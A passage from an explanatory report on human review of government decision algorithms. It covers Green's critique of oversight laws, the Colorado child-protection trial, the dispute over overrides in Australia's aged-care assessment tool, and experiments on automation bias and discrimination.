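| Net benefit, counting a wrong grant as 1 | 250 × 3 − 300 = +450 | 150 − 150 × 3 = −300 |

Review now has a net benefit of 150, although it still increases the number of errors. The office would do much better to review only the refusals. Overriding refusals is worthwhile on average if more than a quarter of the overrides are right, but for grants the share must be more than three quarters.

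The three-to-one ratio is a judgment about people's lives and public money, and data can't determine it. The agency should settle the ratio with the people affected before it sees the results. Otherwise the agency can choose whatever ratio makes its current practice look good.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Many laws assume that reviewers would pass such a test. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that this assumption lacks support. His argument runs roughly as follows:

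1. Governments may use algorithms in high-stakes decisions provided that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if the person can recognize and correct bad outputs.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably.
4. The policies therefore give false assurance, and agencies adopt tools that they should have repaired or rejected.
5. When such a tool causes harm, the blame falls on the person who operated it, not on the leaders and vendors who chose and built it.

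Green's argument rests mostly on the claim that people oversee algorithms poorly. He cites studies in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and told to verify the output. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, so Green also sees a general reason to expect failure when the same staff are asked to check the predictions.

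Green's main example of false assurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

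His example of blame is the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leadership had chosen to use it.

The evidence on Green's central claim is more mixed than his conclusion implies. About 90 percent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, which supports the claim. The Allegheny screeners who caught faulty scores are an exception that Green himself mentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds that training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently, but it also cites operators who identified a system's errors. Whether people can oversee an algorithm seems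 to depend on the office and the task.

His complaint that none of the policies he examined defined meaningful oversight is partly out of date, because the ICO's 2026 draft lists criteria for it. But those criteria concern the reviewer's powers, knowledge and conduct, so an office could meet all of them and still have reviewers who make more errors than they correct.

### What Green would require instead

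Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency without removing people from decisions. The agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm. It would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the tool is, as Green believes is true of police facial recognition. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests.

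A well-tested algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If only one of those conditions holds, Green would leave the decision to people unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm improved it.

The justification must also contain evidence that people can oversee this particular tool. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring the results after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal and respond to comments, as they do for new regulations.

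Public approval does not show whether reviewers catch errors, and a council may vote for a bad tool. Grimon and Mills, who ran the Colorado trial described earlier, warn that findings from online experiments may not carry over to complex social policy. Green's default can also be challenged, because staff deciding without an algorithm make mistakes too, and he does not ask for equivalent evidence about them. Still, the requirement to test people and tool together does not depend on his pessimism, since an agency whose reviewers are good at catching errors could meet it.

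Green also objects that if a tool expands surveillance or entrenches inequality, reviewers who correct its errors make it more effective and harder to oppose. Even a high hit rate would not resolve this objection.

### What the Colorado trial can and cannot answer

The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills is the best-known evidence on the other side. In the February 2026 version, access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent. That figure replaces the 29 percent from the first version, which the earlier section used. The gaps in harm between groups of children also narrowed, but the changes were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

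The trial shows that the score helped the teams, but it had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because state law would not permit it. Green's claim concerns whether people improve on the algorithm, and on that question Grimon and Mills had to rely on a simulation. The first version of the paper explains how Grimon and Mills constructed it from the children whose teams had no score:

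1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30 percent, about the same share as the teams did.
2. Where the teams and the algorithm agreed, they used what actually happened to the child.
3. Where the teams had investigated but the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. Where the algorithm would have investigated but the teams had not, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the harm the child later suffered, and tried a range of values for it.

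The assumption in the third step favors the algorithm, because some of those investigations presumably protected a child. For realistic values of the benefit, the simulated algorithm still did no better than the teams that had the score. This counts against the view that people generally make an algorithm's decisions worse, but the estimate is too imprecise to prove that the teams improved them.

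The trial data also suggest that requiring an investigation of every child with the top score of 20 would have prevented little further harm. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, those whose teams did not have the score later suffered far more harm than average. Most of that excess disappeared where teams had seen the score. The requirement would also have increased the number of investigations by a fifth.

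The teams had a different job from the overseers Green criticizes, because nobody asked them to inspect a machine's proposal. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving such teams a score, but weaker evidence for having an official approve recommendations. Green also wants agencies to carry out this kind of evaluation, although he wants the evidence before adoption.

### Facts that only the reviewer has

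Green's reason for expecting failure is strongest when the reviewer and the algorithm use the same information. In the Colorado trial they used different information, because the model, like Douglas County's, left out the new allegation. A child with no history would get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which the law required the county to investigate. A long history could produce a high score even when nothing the caller described legally counted as maltreatment. Staff who had read the report could correct both scores without being better at forecasting than the model.

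*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. When people and an AI system have little information in common, even imperfect decision-makers benefit from seeing its output, and together they can outperform either alone. As the system improves, full automation eventually outperforms this collaboration, because people make mistakes when they combine the system's advice with their own judgment. One such mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. A caseworker worried by a family's long record does this if a high score makes her feel doubly sure, although the score largely reflects that record.

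An agency can improve its reviews by limiting when reviewers override the system. Suppose the office with 10,000 cases asks reviewers to override only when they can name a relevant fact that the system lacked, such as the recent death of a family caregiver. They might correct 200 errors instead of 400, but make 40 new ones instead of 270. The net reduction in errors would rise from 130 to 160, and the override rate would fall from 6.7 to 2.4 percent.

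Extra facts are not enough, however. The bail judges had them too, and most gave too much weight to facts that predicted little. The agency needs to check whether the facts reviewers cite distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones.

### Choosing between review and other safeguards

Reviewing every case makes most sense when errors are serious and hard to predict, and when reviewers usually know something the system does not. The law may also require it. But at 12 minutes a case, the average in Douglas County, 10,000 reviews take 2,000 hours. If they prevent 130 more errors than they introduce, that is about 15 hours of work for each error avoided. This is a good use of time if the error would leave someone without care, but probably not if it would be a small overpayment.

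Reviewing selected cases concentrates reviewers' time where it does the most good, as with the recommended refusals of care, but it is hard to know which cases to select. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried sending cases to people according to the AI's confidence. Accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of the items, and the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

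Borderline risk scores may also be a poor basis for selecting cases to review, since the caseworkers Eiermann and colleagues studied disregarded mid-range scores. It is safer to select cases by how much harm an error would do or by a known gap in the data, and to check a random sample of the rest. In the EU and the UK, cases that nobody reviews in time become solely automated decisions, so the agency must have a legal basis and safeguards for them.

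Changing the rule or the model works better when errors follow a pattern. If a system never accounts for a recent bereavement, adding one question to the form can help every applicant, while reviewers would have to notice the problem each time. In the first example, review prevented 130 errors. Lowering p from 10 to 8.7 percent would prevent as many without reviewers. After a larger improvement, the agency should run the test again. If p fell to 5 percent while h stayed at 40 percent and f at 3 percent, reviewers would correct 200 errors and make 285, so review would now add 85 errors overall. No model can include every rare circumstance, so people still need a way to report the ones it misses.

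An agency should not use the algorithm if its purpose is unacceptable, if nobody can show that it predicts what matters, or if too many errors would remain after review. Review can pass the test and still leave too many errors. Suppose a facial recognition system is wrong in 96 percent of its matches, as the Detroit police chief said of his department's system. If investigators rejected 90 percent of the wrong matches and none of the correct ones, review would easily pass the test. But out of 1,000 matches, they would still accept 96 wrong ones and only 40 correct ones.

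Staff can make worse decisions without an algorithm, as the Colorado teams apparently did without the score. If the agency does without one, it can still try to improve their decisions with, for instance, better records or clearer criteria.

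## Giving the reviewer the power to change the result

A reviewer who spots a wrong recommendation can correct it only if her agency and the law allow her to. Agencies can choose among at least six arrangements, from a ban on overrides to complete freedom. The choice affects how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

### From no override to free override

If there is no override, the official collects the facts and must accept the algorithm's result. This prevents favoritism, selective adherence, and mistaken changes to correct results. But a wrong result stands until the person affected complains. An official who is sure the result is wrong may also change the answers she entered until the software gives a better one. The person may then get the right outcome, but the false answers stay in the file and will mislead anyone who later uses such files to improve the algorithm.

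Referral lets the official pass a case to someone with the power to change the result. A specialist team that receives all the disputed cases can treat them consistently and notice recurring errors. However, referral delays the decision and leaves it to someone who has probably never met the person affected.

Referral fails if its rules are so narrow, or the process so much trouble, that officials rarely use it. In the earlier example of an office with 10,000 recommendations, free override corrected 400 errors and introduced 270. Suppose reviewers refer half of the cases in which they disagree, and the specialist team accepts 80 percent of the justified referrals and 20 percent of the mistaken ones. That corrects 160 errors and introduces 27, a net gain of 133 compared with 130 under free override, but it leaves 240 more people with the algorithm's original error. If reviewers refer only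 one disagreement in ten, because the rules limit referral to exceptional cases, the net gain falls to about 27.

An agency can also let the reviewer change the result with a supervisor's approval. This is usually quicker than referral, and it still stops eccentric decisions. However, disagreeing with the algorithm then takes two people instead of one, so busy staff have a reason to agree. The supervisor may also have a budget to protect. If she approves every change, requiring her signature only delays decisions.

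Some rules allow overrides in only one direction, for example to raise a person's funding but not to cut it. VioGén, the Spanish police tool, may work this way for risk levels. One-way overrides suit decisions where one kind of error does much more harm than the other, but they leave the less harmful kind uncorrected. In a funding program, every override also adds to spending. An agency with a fixed budget might then make the formula less generous, which would hurt people whose assessors seldom override.

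Requiring written reasons for an override leaves the decision with the reviewer but discourages her from acting on a whim. The agency can also learn from the reasons what the algorithm misses. But writing them takes a few minutes each time, and staff may accept a doubtful result to avoid the paperwork or paste the same sentence into every file. Allegheny's mandatory flag combined two of these arrangements by requiring both a supervisor's approval and a documented reason to close a flagged report.

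Free override lets the reviewer change any result without giving a reason, as bail judges in many American courts can. It corrects errors fastest and protects best against a bad algorithm. It also leaves the most room for the reviewer's own bias, and the agency doesn't learn why its reviewers disagreed with the algorithm.

### How Australian assessors lost the override

Australia's home care program for older people, Support at Home, started on 1 November 2025 without an override for its most important decisions. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the person's priority in the queue (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The assessor still helps prepare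 the support plan, but only within the limits of the algorithms' results (Social Mag, *Aide à domicile*).

The funding algorithm accounts for what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others like it. This description comes from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law.

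The same papers include a review of the tool's trial, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments in three months from April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry examined whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside ordinary funding decisions. It said that running any such system for a period before letting it determine funding would be prudent. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it called the department's option of keeping one an important consideration in its opinion.

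The government removed the human decision anyway. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government chose to do this in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet guidance issued before the launch let assessors adjust results. According to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site, new manuals had removed that power by 1 November 2025 with minimal notice, and assessors felt reduced to data entry.

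The department planned to announce the new manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. It told assessors not to move anyone from, say, level 3 to level 4. If they recommended ongoing home support, they had to accept the algorithm's level. The software still had an override button, but assessors could use it only for purposes such as recommending end-of-life care or a place in a care home.

The department justified the change on the ground that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each funding level, so assessors and the delegates who formally approve their assessments could not choose a different level. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the section does not mention overrides. He sat on the committee that scrutinized the rules, and he said that nothing had suggested to the committee that guidance would prohibit overrides.

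If a rule assigns everyone who meets certain criteria to level 5, a delegate cannot lawfully approve level 6 for any of them, even if no clause forbids overrides. An agency that wants its reviewers to be able to override results therefore has to check the rule that fixes the result, as well as the manual and the software.

### The money at stake and the complaints

The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A one-level mistake changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The article says that about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment and that many did not know how the tool had set their level.

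Aged Care Guide, an Australian information service, reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, which means they changed 59 percent of these 224 decisions. Another 102 requests had no legal standing, and people withdrew 215. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, so 59 percent is not the tool's error rate, but it does show that many people who persisted had good grounds. If the reviewers had to apply the same criteria as the assessors, they could correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a fault in the formula, so some wrong results would have survived the review.

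Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the program's features that often accelerate older people's decline. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said "the worst thing the government did was to disallow assessors to override it."

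These complaints come mostly from people who received too little. People the tool placed a level too high have no reason to complain, so nobody can tell from complaints whether the tool is too strict on average or inaccurate in both directions.

### What the Ombudsman found

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry. In his report, published on 26 October 2026, he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

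Anderson also concluded that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. That would help explain why guidance first allowed overrides and then prohibited them just before the launch.

He called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers led to results. A year earlier, a departmental official had argued the opposite in an internal email, saying that outside experts could examine the algorithm. But the official acknowledged that the rules contained only the first two of the algorithm's three layers and left out the equations for the compounding factors. The department published more about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the new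 material to reproduce a result.

The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, the automated welfare debt scheme.

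One of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to any action.

The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. The report is therefore good evidence that assessors could not correct errors, but it cannot show how many errors there were or how many an override would correct. Anderson also found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. An agency would need to confirm those qualifications before giving assessors an override, because unqualified assessors could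 introduce errors of their own.

### The case for consistency

The department wants people with similar needs to receive the same funding wherever they live and whoever visits them. It also argues that assessors still use clinical judgment when they fill in the questionnaire, and that people can ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision.

The budget strengthens this argument. As of 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. If funds are limited, an assessor who raises one person's level may lengthen someone else's wait, and that other person has no part in the conversation. (The government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to a member of parliament, so money was not the only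 limit. The minister blamed a shortage of capacity among providers.)

However, the algorithm is consistent only in how it processes the answers. Two assessors may score the same woman's memory or mobility differently, and each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate. The Hindustan Times article says these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. It adds that the formula is based on experts' estimates of how much support people need, and that no published evidence shows its results predict the care people later use or how well they do. Such a formula can give everyone too little support even when it treats them all the same way.

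A ban on overrides also makes the outcome depend on who appeals. A person with a determined daughter may get a wrong result corrected within months, while someone who lives alone with dementia may miss the 28-day deadline.

### The narrower route and the stalled bill

In response to the complaints, the department began letting assessors reopen and amend assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that critics called this a workaround. Editing helps if an assessor ticked the wrong box, but if every answer is right and the formula still gives a bad result, the assessor can help the person only by making an answer less accurate.

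*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a further layer of intervention in contested decisions in July 2026. The government announced this referral route, reserved for exceptional circumstances, on 16 October and expects it to open in January 2027. Before the details were final, CareVision, a software vendor, said that clinical delegates would refer complex cases to the department. Anderson welcomed the route but doubted that it would be enough. How many people it helps will depend on what counts as exceptional and how long the department takes.

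On 2 July 2026 the Australian Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill, which would give assessors back the power to change the result. The opposition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored the bill, and the governing Labor party voted against it (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026).

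The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that they believe understates a person's needs or priority, so in effect it allows only upward overrides. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill as introduced would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. The Ombudsman's proposal has a broader test, since a clinically inappropriate result could be too high or too low.

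The bill still needed to pass the House of Representatives. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims the government is blocking it there. In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report again called for a change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment, which suggests the bill had not yet become law. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027. The government has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

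### Care hours in Arkansas and disability budgets in Australia

Some American states had earlier made a similar change in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which also pays for home care. In Arkansas, nurses had used their judgment to recommend how many hours of help a disabled person should receive. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to sort people into groups, and each person's group determined their hours. Many people lost hours even though their condition had not improved, and the nurses could not restore the lost hours.

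Several of those affected sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method, and a trial judge reportedly struck down the method in 2018. The dispute was over whether the department had given the public proper notice of the change. The courts did not rule that a nurse must be able to override a formula, so the case gives little support to that claim. A federal court in Idaho reportedly went further in 2016 and found a formula for disability budgets too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. Anyone citing these cases should check the judgments first.

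Litigation like this can remove a bad method for everyone, which overriding a single decision cannot do. But it took the Arkansas plaintiffs more than a year, and people who need help getting out of bed need a remedy much sooner.

Australia may face the same question again with the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Amendments from 2024 reportedly allow a needs assessment to be turned into a budget by a fixed method. Parliament has since passed another law on how support determinations work and who they apply to, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*. *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) already groups the NDIS with aged care as services where unaccountable algorithms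 assess people's needs.

The aged care experience suggests checking whether the detailed NDIS rules let the official who meets the disabled person approve a different budget. It matters just as much whether a reviewer or tribunal can set a new amount or only order another assessment, because a second assessment with the same formula may well produce the same budget.

### One man, two funding levels short

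Suppose an assessor visits an 80-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. He is having a good morning, and she records what she sees him do. His daughter and his physiotherapist say he falls on most afternoons. The questionnaire captures these falls only in part. The tool assigns him level 3, but the assessor judges that he needs level 5. Each step between levels is worth at least A$5,300 a year, so the difference is at least A$10,600 a year, or about A$200 a week.

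| Power | If the assessor is right | If the assessor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No override | He stays at level 3 unless he asks for a review in time and wins. | He stays at level 3, which is correct. |
| Referral | He gets level 5 if his case qualifies and the department agrees, but probably waits at level 3. | The department can refuse. |
| Override with approval | He gets level 5 once a supervisor signs. | The supervisor can stop the mistake if she looks closely. |
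| Override only to raise funding | He gets level 5 at once. | He is overfunded by at least A$10,600 a year. |
| Override with written reasons | He gets level 5 at once, and the file mentions the falls. | He is overfunded, but an auditor can see why. |
| Free override | He gets level 5 at once. | He is overfunded, and the file doesn't explain it. |

Delay matters even if he wins. If a referral takes three months and the department does not backdate its decision, he misses at least A$2,650 of care, and he may break a hip in the meantime. A supervisor could settle the matter the same week, but she might propose level 4 as a compromise, which would be wrong whichever of the two was right.

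How freely assessors should be able to change a funding level depends on how much worse it is to give someone too little than too much. If the agency considers too little much worse, increases can be wrong more often than cuts and still do more good than harm. The agency could therefore let assessors raise a level immediately, with written reasons, and check a sample afterwards, but require a supervisor's approval before anyone lowers one. An increase of two levels could also prompt a check within days, while the person already receives the extra help.

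None of the field studies of overrides compared these powers within one service, so an agency would have to test this arrangement on its own cases. It should also track total spending. If assessors raise a third of all results, the formula probably sets levels too low, and correcting it would also help the people whose assessors did not change the result.

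## Arranging the order, information and time for review

An assessor with the power to change a result also needs a fair chance of noticing that it is wrong. Her chance depends on when she sees the algorithm's output, what else is on her screen and how much time she has. Most of the evidence on these design choices comes from online experiments with members of the public. It shows how a design can fail, but an agency still has to test the design on its own staff and cases.

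### Judgment first or score first

Many public systems show their result first and then ask the official to confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, copied this sequence from the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi. They wanted to know whether people decide better if they commit to a view before seeing the system's result.

In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An invented AI system also gave a rating, which contradicted the evidence in the third case. Half the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other half gave their own judgment first. The table shows the results for the third case.

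| | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People judged much better before they saw the wrong rating, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw it. Of the 49 people who were right on their own, at least 17 then moved away from the right answer. The remaining difference between the groups, 43.2 percent against 34.2 percent, could easily be due to chance.

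Only 25 people accepted the wrong rating outright, while 58 gave the correct answer and 67 settled on "medium". An agency would record those 67 answers as overrides, although they did not correct the error.

The second experiment used nine cases with clearer evidence and 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. As in the first experiment, people judged better before seeing wrong advice, but judging first did not improve their final decisions. Only about 30 percent of each group corrected the AI in all three cases where it was wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, the AI then give a second opinion, and someone else settle any disagreement. They also cite an experiment by Green and Chen with a better result. People who predicted a defendant's behavior both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment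 first or not at all.

Asking for a judgment first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 members of the public, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. The three designs made others decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

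| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions but did not make them more accurate overall, so people using them probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they chose correctly in about 67 percent of those cases, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. This estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but an agency should check for a similar gap. If the same rates held in an office where 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, a forcing design would correct 19 more errors but add 45 new ones in every 1,000 cases.

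The three forcing designs worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Evidence from real offices complicates the case for having reviewers judge a case before they learn the algorithm's score. Teams in Douglas County, which decided first, largely dismissed the score, while those in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills heard it before their discussion and made better use of it. The laboratory participants had all the relevant evidence in front of them, so a wrong rating could only mislead them, but the score in the Colorado trial summarized a family history that a team might not have had time to read.

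A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to read the new information and record a provisional answer, much as Allegheny's screeners record a recommendation before running the score. She then sees the output and the history behind it, checks the points on which the output and her answer differ, and decides. Nobody else should see her provisional answer at this stage, because people find it harder to abandon a view they have defended in front of colleagues.

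The agency should keep both the reviewer's first answer, given before she sees the algorithm's, and her final decision. Comparing them shows whether the algorithm ever changes her decision, and whether her review ever affects the result, which it doesn't if she gives way every time the algorithm disagrees.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can find an error only if she has something to compare the output with. Suppose a system recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit because her income seems to have doubled. Her caseworker's screen should show:

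- the inputs, with their source and date, such as a payment of £2,400 that her employer reported in March;
- known gaps, for example that the system cannot tell a single payment from a regular wage;
- the uncertainty of the output, such as how often similar recommendations turned out to be wrong;
- facts that the model never saw, such as her letter explaining that she had lost her job and the payment was redundancy money.

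With these four items, the caseworker can spot the mistake in a minute or two. Without the letter, she might reasonably let the recommendation stand. Showing her every field in the database would make the letter hard to find. The EDPS warns against overloading reviewers with information and adds that even the colors on a screen can lead them to accept an output too quickly.

Agencies often don't show staff how uncertain an algorithm's predictions are. Agudo and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation of RisCanvi in which only 18 percent of the prisoners the tool had classified as high risk went on to reoffend. Staff do not see this figure when they use the tool. Agudo and colleagues also cite research by Saura and Aragó, which found that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2 percent of the time.

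The other 82 percent of high-risk labels were not necessarily wrong, because "high" may mean higher than for most prisoners, and supervision may have prevented some crimes. But an official who takes the label to mean that a prisoner will probably reoffend has misunderstood it, and one extra line on the screen could correct that.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores for individual cases, but they are less useful than they sound. One version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and this made no significant difference. A confidence score can direct attention to errors only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Xu and colleagues tried to use an AI's confidence to choose which cases to give to people, but found that it did not tend to be lower when the AI was wrong.

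Warnings about mistakes may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The effect seemed similar whether the AI raised false alarms or missed real cases. The participants were not experts, and the medical task was simulated. The EDPS recommends including examples of the system's failures in reviewers' training and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. Three old cases in which the system mistook a single payment for a wage would probably help the housing benefit caseworker more than a general reminder that algorithms make mistakes.

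### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation tells the reviewer which facts pushed the output up or down. The evidence is mixed on whether this helps her notice bad advice, though designers often assume it does. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate. The EDPS also cites 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that good explanations can reduce automation bias. People valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and there was an incentive such as money.

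In the experiment on meals, 64 percent of those who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at the same time still followed the AI when it was wrong. The explanations did not prevent this, but the experiment cannot show whether they made it worse, because nobody saw a suggestion without an explanation.

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for an AI to make a different recommendation. Participants made simulated hiring decisions with advice from a biased AI. The explanations affected how much participants adopted the AI's bias, so an agency should test an explanation as carefully as the recommendation it accompanies.

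It probably matters whether the reviewer can check the explanation. The housing benefit caseworker can check "Income of £2,400 in March" against a payslip, but she has nothing to check "Financial stability: −0.3" against, even though it sounds scientific. Even a checkable explanation will leave out facts the model never had, so the reviewer still needs the letter.

### Whose bias the review lets through

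Even a reviewer with good information may use it selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found such selective adherence among Dutch citizens, but not among civil servants tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the scandal or the civil servants' profession explains the difference. If the scandal does, officials may become less careful as they forget it. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result from Green and Chen, whose participants followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

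The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, each of whom chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

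Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice either from an AI system that used gender and nationality or from a "fair" version that left them out. The researchers told participants which version they had and warned that relying on the first could lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed advice from the two versions equally often.

Professionals who decided alone favored women and Germans. Those who used the fair version of the AI favored Germans but not women, and those who used the discriminatory version favored men and Germans. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI's bias was in addition to theirs.

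These professionals were far from obedient. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. An office can therefore have a high override rate and still pass on much of its system's discrimination. (The EDPS calls this a field experiment, but it took place online and paid participants a few euros.)

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account, argues that human checks alone are not enough. Similarly, HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment chose among equally qualified candidates in ways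 that reflected the racial bias of the AI's suggestions.

The fair version ignored gender and nationality, but the professionals could still see both on the screen. An agency could hide such details until the reviewer has recorded her provisional answer. The Commission's experiment did not test this, and it would suit some decisions better than others. A caseworker can check whether a payment was a wage without knowing the claimant's nationality, but a child protection supervisor needs to know a good deal about the family to judge a report. A short list of acceptable reasons for overriding would also give reviewers the guidance they asked for.

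### Reasons for rejecting, accepting or both

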